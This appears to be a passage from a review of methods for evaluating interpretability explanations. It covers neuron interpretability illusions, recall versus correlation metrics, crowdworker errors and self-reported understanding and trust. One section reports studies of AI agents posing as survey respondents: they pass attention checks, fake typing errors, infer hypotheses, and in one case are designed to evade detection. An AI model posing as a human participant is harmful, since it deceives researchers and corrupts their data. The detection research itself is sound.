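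The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed across three collections of text. In the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who had searched only one collection would have found a clear pattern, such as song titles in the Quora questions, and been wrong about what the neuron does in the other two.

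To see how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, others contained random sentences, and others contained the top sentences for a random direction, meaning an arbitrary weighted combination of all the neurons. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Sentences in the set | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern |
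|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, though this number comes from a small sample and depends on how the researchers grouped similar descriptions. People found patterns in the random directions just as often as in neurons, so a neuron's top examples looking meaningful is not evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent anything in particular.

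Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that the collections contain very different kinds of sentences. BERT represents each sentence as a list of numbers, or a point in space, and a simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from by its position. The sentence farthest in a given direction will therefore be very different in each collection.

This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The researchers attribute the patterns themselves to BERT placing similar sentences close together. If one question about song lyrics lies far out in some direction, other questions about lyrics probably lie near it and also appear among the top ten. The top ten then share a topic even though the neuron doesn't track that topic anywhere else. In support of this, the researchers found that when people saw a pattern in a neuron's top sentences,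 those sentences tended to be about as close together as nearest neighbors are, and when people saw no pattern, the sentences were more spread out.

People also see patterns that aren't there. Both judges found a pattern in 14 percent of the random sets, and only one judge did in another 38 percent. Some judges reported patterns far more readily than others.

Some of BERT's neurons do track something across all four collections of sentences, but most of the relationships visible in one collection don't hold in all of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted how often common words appeared in each group. In any single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7 percent expected by chance.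 The trend was steady in all four collections for only 1.9 percent of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce in all four.

Researchers might avoid the illusion by using more varied text or by studying simpler units. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, did both. They took their examples from the Pile, a large dataset that includes code, books and academic writing, and studied only "next-token neurons", whose connections to the model's output favor one token (a word or piece of a word), such as "as". They expect these neurons to behave more consistently than general neurons in BERT. They report that each set of top-activating examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, and most sets came from four or more.

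If an interpretation holds for both code and novels, it is less likely to be an accident of one collection. For next-token neurons, researchers have a second source of evidence: they can see which token the neuron promotes without looking at any top-activating examples. But as Neo and colleagues acknowledge, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text. They looked at the top 20 of 10,000 prompts for each neuron and say that this may miss subtler behavior. A more varied collection gives researchers a better set of examples, but still only extreme ones. And most neurons are not next-token neurons, so checking the promoted token helps only with a selected group.

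### What a match with the top examples measures

Researchers often describe a unit in words and then need to check the description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) write in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that perhaps the most common method is to show people the unit's top-activating examples and ask whether the description fits them. They argue that this measures only what they call recall.

Recall is the share of active inputs that contain the concept in the description:

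recall = (active inputs that contain the concept) / (all active inputs)

"Active" means that the unit's activation is above some threshold, for example in the top 1 percent. Precision has the same numerator but a different denominator:

precision = (active inputs that contain the concept) / (all inputs that contain the concept)

Recall and precision measure how well a description predicts when a unit will be active. Recall is the fraction of active inputs that fit the description, and precision is the fraction of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. Raters who see only active inputs provide enough information to calculate recall but not precision, because precision's denominator also includes inputs that fit the description but don't activate the unit.

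Correlation uses both active and inactive inputs. Each input has two numbers, the unit's activation and the presence of the concept, and correlation measures how closely the two rise and fall together. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relationship. When both numbers are simply yes or no, with *a* as the share of inputs that are active, *c* as the share that contain the concept and *b* as the share for which both are true, the formula is

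correlation = (*b* − *ac*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) *c*(1 − *c*))

Suppose a collection has 50,000 images, and 500 of them activate a unit. All 500 show golden retrievers, and there are no other golden retrievers in the collection. Altogether, 6,000 images show dogs. A rater who looks at the top-activating examples and reads the description "dog" will agree that it fits every one of them, so its recall is 100 percent. But only 500 of the 6,000 dog images activate the unit, which gives a precision of about 8 percent. For the correlation, *a* is 0.01, *c* is 0.12 and *b* is 0.01:

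correlation = (0.01 − 0.0012) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.12 × 0.88) = 0.27

Now add that 20,000 images show animals of some kind and that 100 of the golden retrievers are puppies.

| Description | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever puppy | 100 | 20% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Golden retriever | 500 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Dog | 6,000 | 100% | 8% | 0.27 |
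| Animal | 20,000 | 100% | 2.5% | 0.12 |

Raters who see only top-activating examples can reject "golden retriever puppy", but they can't tell which of the other three descriptions is best, because even "photograph" fits every example. Precision has the opposite weakness, since a description that is too narrow also gets a perfect score. Correlation is highest for the right description and falls when a description is too broad or too narrow.

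The same problem affects tests in which people choose between two images. Imagine a participant who has looked at the reference images and wrongly concluded that the unit detects dogs. She has to choose between an image that activates the unit and a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Of the 49,500 inactive images, 44,000 don't show a dog, so 89 percent of the time she picks the right image easily. In the other 11 percent of trials both images show dogs and she has to guess. Her expected score is

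0.89 + 0.5 × 0.11 ≈ 0.94

The participant is right 94 percent of the time with a description whose precision is 8 percent. If the inactive image always came from those that activate the unit least, as in the original trial, she might never see two dogs in the same trial and could score 100 percent. On trials where both images showed dogs, she would score 50 percent.

### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues expressed the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies in a common mathematical form. Each method compares a list of a unit's activations with a list that records whether the concept is present in each input. This let them test 18 measures in the same way, by starting with the correct list for a concept and making it less accurate.

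In the missing labels test, the researchers deleted half of the concept's labels at random, as if the description covered only some of the right inputs. In the extra labels test, they added labels to random inputs until there were twice as many, as if the description were too broad. A good measure should give the altered list a lower score. They rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1, and a measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of units in both tests. They used real units from image and language models as well as simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

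The measures give different results for real units. AUC in the table is the probability that a measure of the concept ranks a random active input above a random inactive one.

| Measure | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs only | 88% | 60% |

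Recall never fell when the researchers added labels, because adding labels can't make a description fit fewer of the active inputs. AUC also did badly on this test. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the 2023 trial by Zimmermann and colleagues as approximately measuring AUC, since participants choose between a strongly and a weakly activating image. The imaginary participant who scored 94 percent shows why an overly broad description barely affects such a measure.

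Only five measures passed. These were correlation, the F1-score, which combines recall and precision into one number, and three others that also account for both kinds of error. Most of the failures happened because the units were rarely active. When a unit is active on very few inputs, doubling the labels still leaves nearly all inactive inputs correctly unlabeled, so measures such as AUC barely change. For units active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every measure except recall could detect extra labels.

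Randomly added labels might not resemble the mistakes people make, since nobody describes a unit as "golden retrievers and a random assortment of other things", so the researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories. The results were nearly identical. They also relate the tests to familiar errors. A description is too broad if it leaves out the context, such as "bird" for a unit that responds only to flying birds. It is too narrow if it names only one of several unrelated things that the unit responds to.

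Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also used units whose meaning they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer that stand for its categories, and checked whether each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88 and recall 0.67. Precision had failed a sanity check but scored 0.80, almost as high as the F1-score at 0.81. A measure that fails a check can still be useful on some units, but relying on it alone is risky.

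### Sampling across the activation range

Testing people on randomly chosen inputs would avoid this problem, but it is inefficient for a unit that is rarely active. In the golden retriever example, a random sample of 100 images would contain, on average, one that activates the unit. Participants could score almost perfectly by always saying that the unit is inactive.

This problem is especially severe for sparse autoencoders, which are now a common tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that researchers train to break a layer's activations into components, called features, only a few of which are active on any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. Because training encourages features to be active rarely, nearly all randomly chosen inputs give a participant no information about what a feature responds to.

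Bills and colleagues (2023) developed a method for evaluating descriptions of neurons in language models. A language model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers correlate these predictions with the real activations. To save effort, they used a mixture of highly activating and random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied the method to sparse autoencoder features, using a similar mixture and a rank correlation.

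Such a mixture is better than top-activating examples alone, but it still greatly overrepresents them. Suppose researchers test the description "dog" on 25 images of golden retrievers that activate the unit and 25 random images. About three of the random images will show dogs, and usually none of these will activate the unit. The correlation in this sample is about 0.89, compared with 0.27 in the whole collection. About 4 percent of the time, the random images will include no dogs, and "dog" will look like a perfect description. This agrees with Huang and colleagues (2023), who, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, found that descriptions from the 2023 method with very high correlations on such a mixture often had relatively low F1-scores.

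Researchers can keep the efficiency of choosing active inputs on purpose if they correct for it afterwards. Suppose they sample 25 of the 500 active images and 100 of the 49,500 inactive ones. Each active image in the sample then represents 20 images in the collection, and each inactive one represents 495. If 11 of the inactive images show dogs, the researchers can estimate that the collection contains about 11 × 495 = 5,445 dogs that don't activate the unit. The estimated precision is

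500 / (500 + 5,445) = 8.4%

This is very close to the true value, although participants had to look at only 125 images. Without the correction, the researchers would have calculated 25 / (25 + 11) = 69 percent. The estimate would vary between samples, but even with 8 or 14 dogs it would be between about 7 and 11 percent.

Real units activate to different degrees, so researchers should also divide the active inputs into bands, from weak to strong, and sample from each. Reporting accuracy for each band would show where people's predictions stop working, as the results at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles did. An overall score can then weight each band by how many inputs it contains. Researchers should also repeat the test on a different collection, since even a perfect sample of Quora questions would not have revealed what neuron 221 responds to in novels.

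Researchers should also include inputs that fit the description but don't activate the unit, as they should for the unit that seemed to detect stripes. For a unit described as "dog", these might be photographs of poodles. A random sample will contain few such inputs if the concept is rare, but researchers can find them by searching for images that match the description and measuring the unit's activation on each.

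A strongly active unit usually has more influence on the rest of the network, so researchers who want to predict a unit's largest effects could reasonably give the upper bands more weight. But "dog" still wouldn't be a good description of the golden retriever unit, because the images it wrongly covers don't activate the unit at all.

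## Crowdworkers as participants

Most participants in the studies described so far were crowdworkers, people who do short tasks on an online marketplace for small payments. The explanations are usually meant for other people, such as engineers who repair models or doctors who rely on them. Premise 3 is that the participants represent those users.

Researchers have to ask separately whether crowdworkers pay attention, whether they have the necessary knowledge, and whether they resemble the intended users. In a study of explanations for a model that classifies skin lesions, an attention check would catch a worker who clicks through without looking at the pictures, but not one who studies every picture without knowing what an irregular border looks like. It would also miss a nurse who knows a good deal about skin but may read an explanation differently from a dermatologist, because she isn't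 responsible for a patient and will never use the model again.

### How often workers are wrong

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how often crowdworkers make mistakes on a simple task. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the name of a concept and fifteen images, and selected the images that contained it. The researchers instructed them to look up any term they didn't know, such as "ground beetle", with an image search. They accepted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 percent.

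One study estimated the crowdworkers' error rate by choosing five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and having nine workers label each of 300 images. The workers disagreed with the dataset's labels 13 percent of the time. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes in the dataset, and the figure doesn't distinguish careless errors from those caused by ignorance. But these were experienced workers judging easy concepts, so the rate is probably higher for difficult ones.

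An error rate of 13 percent does a lot of damage when a concept is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images contain it. A worker who errs 13 percent of the time finds 87 of them, but she also wrongly selects 13 percent of the other 9,900 images, which is 1,287. Only 87 of her 1,374 "yes" answers are right, or 6 percent. If *n* workers all say yes to an image, the probability that it contains the concept is

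P(concept | *n* yes) = 0.01 × 0.87ⁿ / (0.01 × 0.87ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.13ⁿ)

This gives 31 percent for two workers and 75 percent for three. The formula assumes that workers wrongly say yes as often as they wrongly say no, and that their errors are independent. Careless clicks are probably independent, but errors from ignorance often aren't. If all three workers think that a salamander is a lizard, their agreement is no better evidence than one worker's answer.

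Errors like these also distort the correlation between a description and a unit's activation. If a unit responds to exactly the 100 images that contain the concept, the right description has a correlation of 1.00. With labels from one worker who errs 13 percent of the time, the measured correlation falls to 0.21.

### Getting more from fewer labels

Most earlier crowdsourced evaluations measured only recall, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to measure the correlation across all inputs. Having three workers label every image in their dataset would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron, so they looked for ways to use fewer labels.

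They chose the images by importance sampling, which means picking the most informative inputs more often and then weighting the results to correct for this, as in the golden retriever example. The correlation depends most on images where the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept are both far from average. The researchers can measure the activation on every image, and they used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to guess whether the concept is present. The probability of picking image *x* was

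*q*(*x*) ∝ |*a*(*x*) *c*(*x*) + 0.001|

where *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation and *c*(*x*) is SigLIP's guess, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The small constant is there to give every image some chance of selection. Workers still supply the labels, so a bad guess by SigLIP wastes money but doesn't by itself bias the result. The method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as random sampling for the same accuracy.

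The researchers then pooled the ratings with Bayes' rule, as in the formula above, instead of an average or a majority vote. They tried two starting probabilities, or priors: 1 percent for every image, and SigLIP's own estimate for each image. If SigLIP puts the probability at 50 percent, one "yes" raises it to 87 percent. A "yes" and a "no" cancel out. Pooling with SigLIP's estimates reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

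With both methods, two workers rated 90 images for each description, at a cost of $0.72. The full study covered five description methods on 100 random neurons in each of two image-recognition networks, so evaluating all 1,000 descriptions cost $720. The researchers estimate that equally accurate results would otherwise have cost $108,000.

The table gives the average correlations over the two networks.

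| Description method | How it finds a description | Correlation, 1% prior | Correlation, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the whole range of activations | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches concepts to activations with an image-text model | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| INVERT | Searches for the category that best separates strong from weak activations | 0.10 | 0.14 |
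| MAIA | A language model runs experiments on images | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models describe the top-activating examples | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Linear Explanations came first on both networks with either prior. Two members of the team had developed both it and CLIP-Dissect. The version they tested learned its descriptions from SigLIP, so SigLIP's estimates may favor it. With the 1 percent prior it still led, but on one network its lead over Describe-and-Dissect was too small to rule out chance. The order of the last three methods depended on the prior.

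Even the best correlations are low. They are also lower than those from an automated evaluation that used SigLIP instead of workers. The researchers suggest that errors in the workers' labels may explain the difference.

### Concepts that need expertise

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their corrections can't make up for workers' lack of domain knowledge. A crowdsourced evaluation might therefore favor simple descriptions over complex ones that require such knowledge, so the researchers suggest recruiting experts to judge the complex ones.

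The golden retriever unit shows how this could happen. It is active on 1 percent of images, while 12 percent show dogs. Suppose one worker labels every image. For the last column, suppose she finds breeds hard to recognize, so she errs on 20 percent of images when judging "golden retriever" but only 5 percent when judging "dog".

| Description | Correlation without errors | 13% errors on both | 20% errors on the breed, 5% on "dog" |
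|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

If workers make errors at the same rate on both concepts, the right description scores only slightly higher than the wrong one, because random errors lower the scores of rare concepts more. If the specific concept is also harder to recognize, the wrong description scores higher, and researchers would conclude that the unit detects something every worker can recognize.

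Something similar could have lowered the scores of the language-model methods in the real study, since they can write very detailed descriptions. It probably wasn't the main cause, because those methods also scored below Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect in the automated evaluation, which involved no workers. However, SigLIP might also handle such descriptions poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues think these methods did poorly because they focus on the highest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of the descriptions varies from neuron to neuron.

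### Experts and novices

Borowski and colleagues found no advantage for people familiar with image-recognition networks, but their test was easy and their sample was small. Studies of people with different levels of knowledge of the subject matter give more reason to expect a difference.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people with varying knowledge of birds to identify species from photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation and answered again. Some correct suggestions came with wrong explanations. According to Baer and colleagues, the wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts.

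This is likely because experts can check an explanation against things the AI doesn't mention. Morrison and colleagues note that ornithologists tend to know more about a species' habitat, its migration and how males differ from females. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of what people want from explanations of a bird classifier, one participant said that feet distinguish very few species. Someone who didn't know this might have accepted a highlighted foot as a good reason.

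Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied how familiar the material was. Their 96 participants saw a network's classifications of handwritten digits, explained with examples. Some digits were the familiar 0 to 9, and others were in Kannada, an Indian script. Familiarity greatly changed how long people took, whether they thought a classification was correct, and how helpful they found the explanations. These are mostly measures of people's reactions, but they show that average results for one set of digits can be a poor guide to results for the other.

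Expertise doesn't always affect people's responses to AI in the same way. Morrison and colleagues describe a chess experiment in which expertise reduced trust in the AI, and a manufacturing study in which more experienced practitioners were more accepting of explanations. So researchers can't test novices and apply a standard correction for experts.

Novices can also gain more than experts from a correct explanation. For example, an explanation of which wing markings identify a species might raise novices' accuracy from 55 to 75 percent but experts' only from 85 to 87 percent, because most experts already knew the markings. If the tool is intended for experts, a study of crowdworkers would then find a benefit of 20 percentage points when the intended users gain only two. If many of the explanations were wrong, the same study could exaggerate the harm to experts.

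Even crowdworkers with the right knowledge may not represent the intended users. Someone who earns five cents for a fifteen-second task has little reason to investigate an odd result, whereas an engineer who suspects a fault may spend a week on one unit. That difference could lead crowdworkers to score lower than the intended users would. To find out how much it matters, researchers need to give the same test to some of the intended users.

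### When bad answers raise a score

Random errors usually lower scores, pulling accuracy toward 50 percent in a test with two choices. Suppose a group answers 90 percent of questions correctly when paying attention but clicks at random on a fifth of them. Its score will be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent. If the explanation and control groups both do this, the measured benefit of the explanation shrinks by a fifth.

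Careless workers are therefore unlikely to be the reason for an inflated score, unless they are mostly in the control group. For example, both groups might score 70 percent with full attention because the explanation has no effect. If only the control group gets bored and guesses on a fifth of the questions, its score drops to 66 percent, and the explanation appears to add four percentage points.

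Researchers can also inflate scores by the way they screen out careless workers. Suppose 100 people learn nothing from an explanation and guess on twenty questions with two choices each. If the researchers assume that anyone who scores below 50 percent wasn't trying and remove them, about 59 people will remain, with an average score of 57 percent. Applying the same rule to the control group would cancel the advantage in this example, but the score of the group with explanations would still be inflated if the researchers reported it alone.

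Attention checks that don't depend on test performance avoid this problem if researchers set the rule in advance. In a psychology study, *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, participants had to copy the word "fiSH" with the same capitals, and the researchers excluded the 69 of 509 recruits who didn't. But even a good check changes the population. Colin and colleagues dropped more than a third of their recruits, so their results describe fairly careful crowdworkers.

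Adapting a study to its participants can raise scores too. If workers do badly in a pilot, researchers may shorten the explanations, replace unfamiliar concepts or choose clearer test images. These changes can be sensible, since a test on which everyone guesses is useless. But if users will face the harder cases in practice, they may perform more like the workers in the pilot than those in the published study. Selecting descriptions by the workers' ratings causes a related problem, because this may favor the descriptions that lay people find easiest to check, like "dog" in the table above.

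### Workers who use language models

A worker can now have a language model do some or all of a task. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes partial use, such as asking a chatbot to improve an answer, from full delegation, in which an AI agent reads the instructions and completes the study. In their pilot study on Prolific, another recruitment platform, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove they used a language model, but one response included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Rilla and colleagues also cite research in which up to 24 percent of workers used language models despite instructions not to.

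*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers about collecting written answers online. Forty-four percent had noticed language-model use in their data. Nearly all of that group had expected it, but half hadn't known what precautions to take. The 44 percent is a share of researchers, so it doesn't show how many answers came from language models.

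Attention checks offer little protection against automated respondents, because they were designed to catch distracted people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. The respondent also gave consistent answers for an invented person and made plausible typing mistakes.

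Answers written by a chatbot, unlike careless clicks, can make participants appear to understand more than they do. When a study asks participants to describe a model's rule in their own words, a worker can paste the examples into a chatbot and submit its reply. The researchers then credit the worker with a rule that the chatbot found. Westwood reports that his automated respondent could infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. In a study of explanations, such a respondent might guess that the explanation is expected to help and report understanding the model better after seeing it.

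Westwood showed that automated respondents can pass as people but did not show how often they do. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common they are in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tested 211 people in person, along with several AI agents, to find checks that agents often fail and people rarely fail. The five best checks included typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. They then ran the survey on seven platforms.

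| Source of participants | Participants | Failed at least one of the five checks |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Some participants who failed the checks may have looked up answers or pasted text, and the checks may miss people who only get help from a chatbot. But participants who failed rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than other participants did, which made the average rating on Mechanical Turk significantly higher than the in-person average. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

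Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for Prolific. The company's own tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. The lead researcher works for Prolific, but Zhang and colleagues found a low failure rate there too. They also asked an expert who knew all their checks to design an agent to evade them. The agent was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned only $1. That may discourage fraud for now, though prices could fall.

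Many of the crowdworker experiments described earlier took place before capable chatbots were widely available, so this problem doesn't explain their results. For new studies, Rilla and colleagues suggest blocking copying and pasting, recording typing behavior, or asking for spoken answers in a live session. Live sessions give the best assurance but take much more of the researchers' time.

### The case for crowdworkers

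Crowdworkers make large samples affordable. Suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and an explanation raises the average score by five points. With ten experts in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, so the researchers would probably miss the effect. With 200 crowdworkers in each group, the standard error is 1.5 points, and they would almost certainly find it. A large study of crowdworkers can therefore be more informative than a small study of experts, even if experts are the intended users, particularly when the question is which of several explanations is best.

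Low costs also make it easier for other researchers to repeat a study. At $720, another laboratory could rerun the comparison of five description methods on new neurons and check whether Linear Explanations still comes first. It couldn't use the same pool of workers, though, because Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to the platform's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Since failure rates on AI checks vary so much between platforms, repeating an older study elsewhere may give a different result because the participants changed.

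Researchers can keep most of these advantages by using crowdworkers to compare many explanations and then testing the best few on a smaller group of intended users. Both groups should answer some of the same questions, including difficult ones that require domain knowledge. If crowdworkers rate "dog" above "golden retriever" and dog breeders do the opposite, the researchers will know that the crowd's ranking doesn't hold for experts.

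## Self-reported understanding, trust and satisfaction

The easiest way to find out whether an explanation helped someone is to ask them. Asking takes a few seconds, and researchers can ask dog breeders and crowdworkers alike without knowing anything about the model themselves. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement on a Likert scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Premise 4 requires a measure to capture understanding and not just its appearance. Ratings do this only if people are good judges of how much they understand.

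Participants can give high ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction even if they answer every question about the model incorrectly. Ratings of perceived understanding are direct evidence of confidence. Confidence matters because a user who thinks she already understands a model has little reason to check its answers. Trust is the belief that a system is reliable and competent, together with a willingness to depend on it. Higher trust is desirable only if the system deserves it. Satisfaction ratings measure how well an explanation met a person's wishes, such as whether it seemed detailed enough, and can show designers what people dislike about a display.

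### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday things such as zippers and can openers. They called this error the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of how 48 items work. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

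Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) also describes adults as much more accurate about those other kinds of knowledge. Someone who thinks she knows the capital of Peru can check by trying to name it. Checking whether she knows how a zipper works is harder, partly because it isn't obvious what a complete answer would include.

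Later research complicates the usual account, in which people lower their ratings because they discover gaps in what they know about the item. In three preregistered studies reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023), people who had tried to explain how a zipper works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain one thing may therefore make people more modest about their knowledge in general. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked whether they understand how a device works sometimes answer an easier question, whether they know how to operate it. On any of these accounts, a high first rating is poor evidence that someone knows the mechanism, but the size of the drop doesn't show exactly how much they overestimated their knowledge.

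Asking people which explanation taught them more has the same problem. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the American defense research agency DARPA, learners often misjudge both how much they have learned and what makes learning effective.

### Confidence about a loan model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on an online platform and saw a table of sixteen loan requests, each with a model's prediction of the borrower's risk of default. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven features of each request.

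The explanations were Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. The average predicted risk was 32 percent, and in one request, having three or more dependents lowered the borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. The table marked features that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in blue. Participants could load more requests, or invent one and see what the model predicted.

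Chromik and colleagues expected this format to produce an illusion of understanding. Someone who knows which features a model uses, and has seen what they contributed in a few cases, may think she knows how the model behaves in general. But features interact, so one that has little effect on the prediction for most borrowers can have a large effect for some.

Forty people recruited from a university mailing list did the study with a moderator, and 107 from Prolific did it alone. They repeatedly rated their understanding on a seven-point scale. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood the effects of individual values and possible interactions.

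| When participants rated their understanding | Average with a moderator | Average alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model's behavior in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants on Prolific rated themselves 4.33 on average before they had seen any explanation, and the explanations raised that average to 4.75. Researchers who had asked only after the explanations might have credited them with the full 4.75, so ratings need a baseline condition as much as test scores do.

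For each of six requests in the test, participants chose which of five ranges, such as 0 to 20 percent, contained the model's prediction. In two other questions, they picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers out of eight. Participants averaged 2.85 with a moderator and 2.66 alone, so they had learned a little. Taking the test barely changed their confidence, but after seeing their results, 45 percent of the moderated group and 67 percent of the Prolific group lowered their ratings. The size of the drop depended on how many answers they had got right, which a general increase in modesty wouldn't explain.

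The Prolific participants explored the explanations for an average of 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8 minutes in the moderated group. They did slightly worse on the test but were more confident in their answers. Writing a description of the model's behavior reliably lowered ratings only in the moderated group, so researchers can't count on it to make crowdworkers' ratings more realistic.

The test was demanding. A participant who rated herself at 4 could have been right about the relative importance of the features and still put a risk of 68 percent in the wrong range, so low scores alone don't prove that people overestimated themselves. Their reaction to the scores is better evidence, because it shows that many had expected to do better. Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so the study can't show how much people learned from them. But the Prolific participants ended up less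 confident than they were before seeing any explanations.

### Trust without information

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to comply with a request if it comes with a justification, even an empty one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether something similar happens with software. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no content. An example would be "We recommend this meal because our algorithm selected it." The study found that placebic explanations may produce a similar level of trust to real ones.

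If empty explanations raise trust as much as real ones, an increase in trust doesn't show that anyone learned anything from an explanation, or even that its content mattered. But with about ten people in each group, the true difference in trust would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Real explanations could therefore have produced noticeably more trust than empty ones without the study detecting it. The experiment is more useful as a template for larger studies, which could include a group with empty explanations, just as Colin and colleagues included heatmaps unrelated to the model.

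Results from other studies differ on whether explanations increase trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used a standard trust questionnaire to test explanations of Bayesian optimization, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Explanations in the form of rules, pictures and ordinary language all raised total trust scores. Rules raised scores on five of the questionnaire's six subscales, pictures on three and language on one. Overall, participants also scored higher on "propensity to trust", which is meant to measure a person's general readiness to trust automation. An explanation of one system shouldn't change that readiness much, so some of the increase may reflect a favorable mood.

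In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), by contrast, explanations didn't increase self-reported trust in any condition. The researchers used classifiers with accuracies of 97, 76 and 3 percent, and gave some participants meaningful explanations and others random ones. Adding an explanation lowered trust in the best classifier. The researchers suggest that people expect an algorithm to reason somewhat as they do, and that neither kind of explanation met this expectation. Neither kind led people to trust the worst classifier, as measured by their ratings and by how often they changed their own answers to match its output.

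In the last result, the ratings followed the quality of the classifier, which is reassuring. But a classifier that is wrong 97 percent of the time is easy to distrust, and people can be right to trust or distrust a model without understanding how it works. For example, people who have seen a model fail repeatedly are right not to trust it, even if they don't know why it failed.

### When heatmaps point to the wrong place

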